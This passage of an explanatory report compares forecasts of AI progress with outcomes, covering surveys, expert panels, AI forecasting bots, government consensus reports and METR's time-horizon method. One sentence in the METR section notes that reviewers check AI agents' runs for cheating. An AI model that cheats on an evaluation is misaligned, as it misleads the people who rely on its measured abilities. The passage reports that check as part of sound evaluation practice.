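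The method detects bias in forecasts that give a range of values. For each question, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast at which the true value fell. A true value at the 90th percentile means the forecasters gave only a 10% chance to a value at least that high. If the forecasts are unbiased, the true values are spread evenly across the percentiles. A cluster near the top means that progress has repeatedly been faster than forecast.

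Across all 69 questions, the true values were scattered evenly enough to show no bias. But when Prieto separated the questions by type, forecasters turned out to have underestimated benchmark results and overestimated computing power and numbers of research papers. These errors cancelled in the pooled figures. Economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, also came in slightly below the forecasts, though chance could explain that. A source described as "unbiased about AI" may therefore be biased on every kind of question a reader cares about.

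Prieto doubts that these questions show AI getting better at tests faster than it affects the world. The computing questions included the total power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The direction of the errors has also varied. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak signs that forecasters had expected too much progress.

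Despite the prize money, the tournament's average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site. A score of zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. Questions with more forecasters did not score better, and forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead. Most of the deadlines fell before or very soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

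### Out-of-date starting figures

In a survey for 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 participants came mostly through its newsletter and social media, and they were not typical. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the headline date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In an analysis written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the research organisation Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with what happened.

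| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

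Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Epoch AI counts Cybench as the one clear miss, but it called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" before correcting the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%. With the corrected score, participants were too low by 20 points on one benchmark and almost 13 on another, and too high by 7 on a third. The forecasts were still good, and much better than those in the 2022 tournament, although forecasting one year ahead is also easier.

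The forecasters' largest error was on revenue, partly because the questionnaire gave them an outdated baseline. Its $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the starting date for the forecasts, the companies' combined annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion, so the baseline was about 27% too low.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the printed figure of $4.7 billion. If participants had expected the same growth from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimating growth lowered it by a further factor of 1.40. Multiplied together, these give the total error of 1.9, so the outdated figure accounts for nearly half of it. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth, because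 many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew 4.8 times.

The questionnaire's starting figure for the software benchmark was also out of date. OpenAI's new model, o3, had already scored 71.7%, but the organisers took several weeks to update the listed 55%. Some participants reasoned from the lower number, yet the median forecast was too high. Many had argued that scores rise quickly once they start to climb and that AI companies work especially hard on this benchmark. Such beliefs can outweigh the downward effect of an outdated starting figure.

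The remaining questions dealt with risk and public opinion. Participants gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' cybersecurity capabilities, 65% for their ability to act autonomously and 30% for their usefulness in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on AI's ability to persuade people, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. Any question that depends on a company's own classifications carries this risk. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

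The group's accuracy over one year does not show that its early dates for human-level AI are right. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but were about equally accurate overall. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that benchmarks measure little of what human workers do.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

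FRI set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey the same people about AI every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. A group of superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. The experts put in more effort than most survey respondents, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three questionnaires.

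For most quantities, panellists give a low, a middle and a high value. From these answers, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* calculates that about half of the total spread in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. The median alone doesn't show either kind of spread. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, so a panel of only AI scientists would probably have produced much the same medians.

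The panel's capability forecasts were soon out of date. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and members of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026, so more than three-quarters of the panel had expected a lower score in 2030 than AI achieved over three years earlier.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had between them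 already solved three, which makes the miss a little less dramatic. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps on a different set, since the benchmark's problems change. Either score is far above the median forecast for 2026.

The forecast for a Millennium Prize problem, a 60% chance by 2040, is harder to fault because it favoured the outcome that occurred and did not specify when in those 15 years it would happen. The timing of OpenAI's proof, which came in September 2026, was still unexpected. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in early summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving such a problem before the end of the year.

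Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July.

LEAP also gave panellists an outdated figure, 2%, as the latest share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The economists behind that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. According to Todd, most forecasters expected 4% for the end of 2025, which implied that use would double. If the figures are comparable, it actually grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The forecasters overestimated growth but still underestimated the share of hours, because their baseline was about half the revised midpoint.

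Panellists have since raised their expectations slightly. In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), FRI repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. On the question's ten-point scale, 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is a technology like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

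Superforecasters used to give later dates than experts but now give earlier ones. If artificial general intelligence comes before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports that superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Anyone who adjusts superforecasters' dates on the assumption that they are later than experts' should check that this is still true in the survey wave they are using.

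Even these figures became outdated before the survey closed. The median expert expected the length of tasks AI could manage at that success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### A vote share reported as a probability

FRI described three possible worlds for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. This was the report's most quoted result, but probably its least informative about what experts believe, because the questionnaire had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made.

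These questions have different answers. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why with an example that can be adapted as follows. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a probability p. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it does not, the expert expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway, since people judge such things differently. The expert's best forecast of the vote share is then:

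expected share = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

An expert who believes that rapid progress is 23% likely should answer 36%. On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% believes that rapid progress is only about 4% likely. If the expert expects 10% of the panel to be wrong whether or not progress is rapid, an answer of 23% implies a belief of about 16%. Only someone who expects the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same number to both questions.

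The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading the question. Some respondents probably gave a probability and others a share. Since nobody knows which question each person thought they were answering, nobody can recover their beliefs from the answers.

FRI corrected the text after titotal and a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question, arguing that "Was progress rapid?" has no objective answer, so nobody could score it, whereas anyone can count a vote in 2030. They added that the report's five main findings rest on many other questions. Both points are fair, but the first is about scoring forecasts in 2030, and most readers wanted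 to know what experts thought in 2025. Titotal suggests asking experts for both a plain probability and a forecast of the vote. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence has a better form, since it asks for the *probability* that more than half of the panel will agree.

Bouchard also raises an objection that the correction does not address. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus do not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. People who expected less progress than this had no lower option, and may have taken "slow" as a hint about what was normal.

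### AI systems as forecasters

A forecaster can now also ask an AI system for a probability, which takes minutes and costs little. Hiring a team of superforecasters, as Alexander notes, takes weeks and thousands of dollars. Two ongoing competitions measure how accurate AI forecasts are.

The first is ForecastBench, run by FRI. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ForecastBench* as a set of 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly renews. Because the questions concern future events, an AI system cannot have memorised the answers. Dataset questions ask how a published series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will move, while market questions come from prediction websites, including Metaculus and Polymarket.

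In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

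Calling a system "indistinguishable" from superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling it "equal" to them. The test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI, so two equally good forecasters would often differ this much by chance. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so these systems could well be somewhat worse than superforecasters even though the test did not detect a difference.

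Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answer different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal process. FRI accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

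The objection about the date is sound, although Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result. The other competition, Metaculus' FutureEval, avoids the problem. Developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, and compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. A team of professional forecasters answers some of the same questions each season, which keeps the human baseline current.

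In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would often differ by more than that (p = 0.935). The gap was large a year earlier.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
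| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Zero would mean the teams were level. The new baseline therefore supports FRI's conclusion, at least for the best systems on questions of this kind. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as reporting that professionals have led every season "by a large margin". That was fair until mid-2025 but does not hold for 2026.

The choice of bot matters a great deal. The combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. General-purpose models with a search tool also lag behind specialised systems. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which finished 33rd among 1,130 people in another Metaculus contest in spring 2026, but 33rd of 54 among those who answered most of the questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports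 that specialised AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer edition of that contest in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

A forecaster should also check where an AI system's forecast comes from. On ForecastBench, the systems can see the current market price for market questions. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it had in effect copied them. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 entries on the benchmark scored worse than the market price they had been given, and that none demonstrably beat it. When an AI system agrees with a prediction market, it may therefore be repeating the market price rather than providing independent evidence.

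### From short questions to AI progress

The two competitions provide little evidence about whether AI systems, or the people they have caught up with, can forecast AI. All 297 questions in FutureEval's spring season, for example, were about events due within months. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one of these systems, notes that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily carry over to others. This happened in the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters were as accurate as the experts overall but much worse on AI.

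One likely reason is that different habits work for different questions. Over a few months most things stay roughly as they are, so forecasters learn to distrust dramatic change and stay close to the historical average. That is why the no-change rule was so hard to beat in 2022. The habit works badly for AI benchmarks, because scores often multiply before they level off. Todd admits overlooking that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will therefore be far too low.

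Forecasters also get less useful feedback on AI questions. Someone who answers hundreds of questions about elections and interest rates soon learns which habits work, but questions about AI in 2030 or 2040 resolve too late to provide that feedback. By the time a benchmark question resolves, scores may be so close to the maximum that the benchmark is no longer useful for practice.

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. Some of the specialists Alexander consulted doubt that there is anything to explain. They are partly right, since unlikely outcomes do sometimes happen and related forecasts tend to be wrong together. But bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because forecasters mostly expected too little progress on benchmarks in Steinhardt's experiment, the 2022 tournament and LEAP. The first two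 overlapped in time and both included the MATH benchmark, so they are not fully independent evidence, but LEAP asked about other benchmarks three years after the tournament. The AI Digest survey suggests that the error is avoidable, since a group of enthusiasts who followed AI closely predicted several benchmark results fairly accurately a year ahead.

Many questions about AI are also conditional, such as how much a new law would slow progress if it passed. When FRI tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed partly to misunderstand the conditional ones. In November 2026, the specialists Alexander consulted thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and FRI was preparing an experiment to measure the difference.

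## Consensus reports by governments and expert committees

Surveys and panels collect many people's forecasts and average them. Governments more often ask a group of experts to write a joint report. The report carries more authority than a survey or panel median, but it takes months to write and usually contains few forecasts that anyone can score.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

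The International AI Safety Report is the best-known text of this kind. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run its secretariat.

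More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, but only about 30 of them wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the content, and the Chair had final responsibility.

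The *International AI Safety Report* reflects a looser consensus than the UN's climate reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Its panel gives only technical feedback, so a country does not endorse the findings by nominating a member. The contributors also "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (Bengio, 2025). The first edition's panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce, but the second edition's list of nominating countries does not include the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

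A second international series has begun. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a broader remit, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

### How quickly the evidence ages

Writing for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the edition came out in January, OpenAI announced test results in which its new model, o3, beat every earlier system on several of the hardest benchmarks. Bengio, the Chair, added a note saying that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. His note was the most useful forecast in the edition, because the main text allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress.

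The interim updates of autumn 2025 shortened the delay, but the second edition still had a cut-off, and covers evidence published before December 2025.

The table compares each edition with what followed. The first edition's figures for mathematics and coding come from the second edition's retrospective account of how well AI systems had performed.

| Edition | Subject | Position at the cut-off | What followed |
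|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Mathematics | Under 2% on FrontierMath | Olympiad gold in July 2025; 41% on FrontierMath by December |
| January 2025 | Coding | Reliable on some tasks of under 10 minutes | About half an hour within a year |
| January 2025 | Agents | Unreliable at long tasks on computers | OSWorld score up from about 5% in 2024 to at least 66% in 2025 |
| February 2026 | Mathematics | Unable to solve problems that need new insight | Navier–Stokes problem solved in September 2026 |
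| February 2026 | Coding | 80% success on half-hour tasks | 80% success on three-hour tasks by May 2026 |
| February 2026 | Agents | Unable to carry out multi-day projects alone | Often finishing software tasks of a day or more by December 2026 |

Most of these statements were true at the time of writing, but some of the figures in *International AI Safety Report 2026* were out of date when it was published. It puts the length of software tasks that the best systems complete half the time at just over two hours, although METR had measured nearly five hours in December. For FrontierMath, it cites GPT-5's score of about 25%, when the best score was already about 41%.

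The statement about new insight aged worst because it describes a limit rather than a score. It was presented as a view most experts shared, and it held for only seven months. It was already questionable in February, since the same edition mentions AI systems that had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs.

The edition's forecasts also underestimated progress in mathematics and coding. It cited a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave AI even odds of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, a level that AI had far exceeded by September 2026. The edition also calculated that if the trend in coding continued, systems would complete tasks lasting several hours, with 80% success, by 2027. AI reached three hours in May 2026.

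The edition's economic findings are less outdated, because a year-old report is a better guide to things that change slowly. The edition found no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs such as writing.

Syntheses also repeat other people's numbers, sometimes with mistakes. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, puts the best 2025 score on OSWorld at 66.3%, below the human baseline of 72.35%. Epoch AI's corrected figure is 72.6%, just above the baseline. For the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) gives the index's figure as nearly 100%, while Epoch AI counted 80.9% at the end of 2025. The index may be using a different scale, but a forecaster who needs the number should check the original test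 results.

### The OECD's four scenarios

For its picture of the future, the 2026 edition relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, reviewed research available up to October 2025, interviewed nine specialists and extended recent trends. They then described four ways AI could develop:

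- **Progress stalls.** The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed prompting and checking.
- **Progress slows.** AI systems are useful assistants that can handle clearly defined tasks lasting hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** They can do many professional tasks that take a person about a month, as long as the work is entirely digital.
- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people in most or all cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag behind.

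The paper compares its scenarios using the OECD's AI capability indicators. These nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD put the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on every scale. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical and only describe the scenarios.

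The paper also projects the length of software tasks that AI will complete half the time. It starts from GPT-5's figure of 137 minutes and varies only the growth rate.

| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Problem solving | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
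| Continues | Same pace as before | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month | 5 | 4 |

Each day in this table represents 24 hours of work, because the paper treats a month as 43,830 minutes. Its "24 days" is 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. Reading it as 24 working days would underestimate the forecast by a factor of three.

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities, because they think the evidence is too uncertain. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for the scenarios. They range from no progress to superhuman AI, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could count against them.

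The nine specialists interviewed had expectations for 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, which is the closest the paper comes to a central forecast. Some also thought superintelligence was plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The timing of the fastest scenario depends heavily on its assumed 10% speed-up in each doubling, which the paper calls "relatively arbitrary". With a 30% speed-up, the scenario would arrive in 2027. With a 3% speed-up it would arrive in 2034, and with none in 2037.

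The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a narrower range of outcomes. It groups five scenarios into three paths, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and includes no path in which progress stops.

A forecaster who finds the four scenarios in both the OECD paper and the International AI Safety Report should treat them as one piece of evidence. The OECD worked with the report's writers, and seven of the nine people it interviewed hold positions on the report, Bengio as Chair and six others as senior advisers. If these people share a blind spot, it will appear in both documents.

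### Which scenario fits 2026

In the paper's scenario where progress stalls, the length of software tasks that AI can complete levels off at 274 minutes by 2030. This is twice GPT-5's figure, and the paper rounds it to 4 hours. METR's December 2025 estimate was already higher, at nearly five hours, so AI had passed the scenario's 2030 level about two months before the paper came out on 3 February 2026.

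The stricter measure, 80% success, gives a similar result. GPT-5 managed 26-minute tasks at that rate in August 2025. The "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios both imply a little over an hour nine months later, because a 10% speed-up makes almost no difference so early. METR measured 186 minutes in May 2026. If the two measurements are comparable, task length doubled almost three times, while even the fastest scenario implied little more than one doubling.

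In mathematics, the "slows" scenario has AI reasoning at the level of a researcher by 2030, while the "continues" scenario has it outclassing experts in many fields by then. Solving two Millennium problems in 2026, more than three years before that date, fits the "continues" scenario at least as well as the "slows" scenario.

In software and mathematics, 2026 looks most like the beginning of the "accelerates" scenario. But one would expect the fastest progress in these subjects, because developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, and this works best when a computer can check them, as it can with code and formal proofs. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version of the stalled scenario in which AI gets much better at coding and proving theorems but the skill does not spread to other work. The results of 2026 go well beyond that version, in which the problem-solving score rises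 only from 2 to 3, but it is still unclear whether the skill will spread.

The "accelerates" scenario also requires scores of 4 or 5 for social skills, memory, vision and robotics, and proofs provide no evidence about those. For AI as a whole, "progress continues" is the safer description so far. The paper also allows for fast progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, so one year of progress is not enough to tell what AI will be like in 2030, though it can be a reason to change the weights that seemed reasonable for the four scenarios in October 2025.

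### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a longer series of reports, which makes it possible to check older expectations. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed it after finding that questions about AI's long-term future were too large for a single study, and Stanford University accepted the plan in 2014. A standing committee recruits a new panel every five years to answer the same questions.

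The first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in 2016, and the second published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in 2021. Four of their statements can now be checked, the second and third against the 2026 safety report.

| Year | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Autonomous transport will soon be commonplace | Too optimistic: driverless taxis run in some cities, but experts expect deployment to be limited even in 2030 |
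| 2016 | Home robots will have only narrow uses for the foreseeable future | Right so far: in February 2026, general-purpose AI still could not do useful housework |
| 2016 | In the near term, AI will replace tasks rather than jobs | Right so far: there was no effect on overall employment by early 2026 |
| 2021 | Independent mathematical discovery is still an open challenge | True at the time, but AI met the challenge within five years |

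The first panel was too optimistic about cars but right about home robots and jobs. Its biggest miss is not in the table, because checking a report's claims one by one cannot reveal what the report left out. The 2016 report discusses applications of AI in separate chapters on transport, health, education and other areas of life, but it does not describe one system that could write essays, code and legal drafts for anyone who asked. ChatGPT, which does this, appeared six years later.

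The third report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way" and that scaling, or training models with ever more computing power and data, is reaching its limits. Ten days later Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is compatible with the finding about scaling, because developers now get much of their improvement from training after the initial stage and from letting models reason for longer. Still, people have predicted the end of scaling before, and the panel's successors can check this prediction in 2031. Stanford's own summary, in HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), is that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance".

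### Older official verdicts

Governments were commissioning verdicts on AI long before these series began. Three became famous, two for scepticism and one for optimism.

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the US agencies that had funded a decade of research on machine translation. It found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much, and it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful results. The agencies cut most of the funding. The committee was right about the systems it examined and right to recommend research on language and tools to help human translators. Good general-purpose machine translation took decades more. But the committee was too pessimistic about useful results, since Canada was translating its weather forecasts by machine by the late 1970s.

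In a 1973 report for the UK's Science Research Council, the British mathematician James Lighthill concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The government then ended support for AI at all but a few universities. Lighthill's main technical argument was correct. In many problems the number of possibilities multiplies with every step, so a program that searches through them can solve a toy example but fail on a real one. He did not foresee that programs would learn from data which possibilities to ignore. He also predicted that the field would split, with engineers taking over practical automation and biologists taking over models of the brain. Instead, networks loosely inspired by the brain became the basis of practical AI.

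Japan's government was too optimistic about its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and was meant to produce computers within ten years that could reason, translate and converse in ordinary language. The project cost about $400 million and produced working prototypes of parallel computers, which carry out many operations at once, but cheaper ordinary machines soon overtook them and few people used the results. The planners correctly expected that parallel hardware would be important and that people would want to talk to computers, but they were wrong to rely on explicit logical rules, and their target date was roughly thirty years too early.

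The three famous cases show errors in both directions, though they are not a fair sample of official reports. The two sceptical reports described existing systems accurately but overestimated how long their weaknesses would last. The Japanese planners largely foresaw what computers would eventually do, but were much less accurate about how this would be achieved. The sceptics' record is also hard to score because their reports led governments to cut funding, which probably helped make the following decade as disappointing as they expected.

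### What consensus reports can anchor

People who write such reports can reply that forecasting is not their purpose. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) offers a "snapshot" of research that is "not yet settled science". The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* says of scenarios, "They are not predictions." Ministers from different countries can argue more productively about policy if they first agree on what AI can do. A slightly old account that many specialists have checked may serve that purpose better than a newer, unchecked one.

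This defence works well for statements about the present and for scenarios that officials use to test their plans, but less well for lists of what AI cannot do. A minister who reads in February that AI cannot solve problems requiring new insight will naturally plan for the rest of the year on that basis, whatever the writers intended.

Forecasters can use the agreed facts as lower bounds. If the February 2026 edition reports 80% success on half-hour software tasks, a reader in December can be confident that the best systems do at least that well on the same kind of test. But the figure appears to come from GPT-5, so it will be 16 months old by then, and a newer measurement or an extension of the trend would be a better starting value. The lower bound applies only to test scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systems often do worse in practice, and cites a study in which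 experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%.

Statements in these reports about what AI cannot do are safer to read as "nobody had shown this by the cut-off date", and they should not serve as upper bounds. For a forecast about the following year, the date is often the most useful part of such a statement.

The reports are also useful for identifying open disputes. Experts disagree about whether skill at mathematics will carry over to fields such as law, and about how much AI will speed up AI research. On the second question, the 2026 edition cites a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that progress like that of 2018 to 2024 would soon be compressed into two years, while superforecasters gave 8%. A forecaster can cite the report as evidence that the question is open, but the report doesn't give a reason to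 prefer either estimate.

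## Measurements of current AI systems

Forecasting AI progress requires estimating how good AI is now and how fast it is improving. Survey respondents usually guess both, and their picture of current AI may be months out of date. A forecaster who starts from a test result has to guess only the rate of improvement, and can usually look up the result's margin of error. A measurement is therefore a better starting point than a prediction, provided the forecaster adds a growth rate, because using the test result alone as a forecast assumes no progress.

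### Four organisations that test AI

Two of the main testers are government bodies. One is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which focuses on national security and public safety. It had tested over 30 leading models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had mostly shared its results with officials and AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from about 10% in early 2024.

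The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download and run, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best models. Forecasters can easily use this lag as an anchor. If it holds, an ability that leading models first show in December 2026 should reach downloadable Chinese models around August 2027. But the estimate averages over many benchmarks, so the lag for any one ability could be much longer or shorter.

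The other two testers are independent research organisations. Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI has also tested six models on office tasks from its own staff, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the index.

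METR publishes the time horizons used in earlier sections. In November 2026 it reported that the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Forecasters rely on this measure more than on almost any other.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon expresses the difficulty of tasks as the time people need to complete them, not the time the model spends on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

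To get human times for the calculation, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks against the clock, with the same instructions as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate.

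The AI model then makes six separate attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

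METR initially estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.58. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by 0.56. The predicted success rate falls to 36% on tasks of four and a half hours and to 26% on tasks of eight hours, so a model can still succeed fairly often on tasks well beyond its 50% horizon.

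These are averages over tasks that differ widely. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a given two-hour task, GPT-5 is therefore more likely to succeed consistently or fail consistently than to succeed about half the time.

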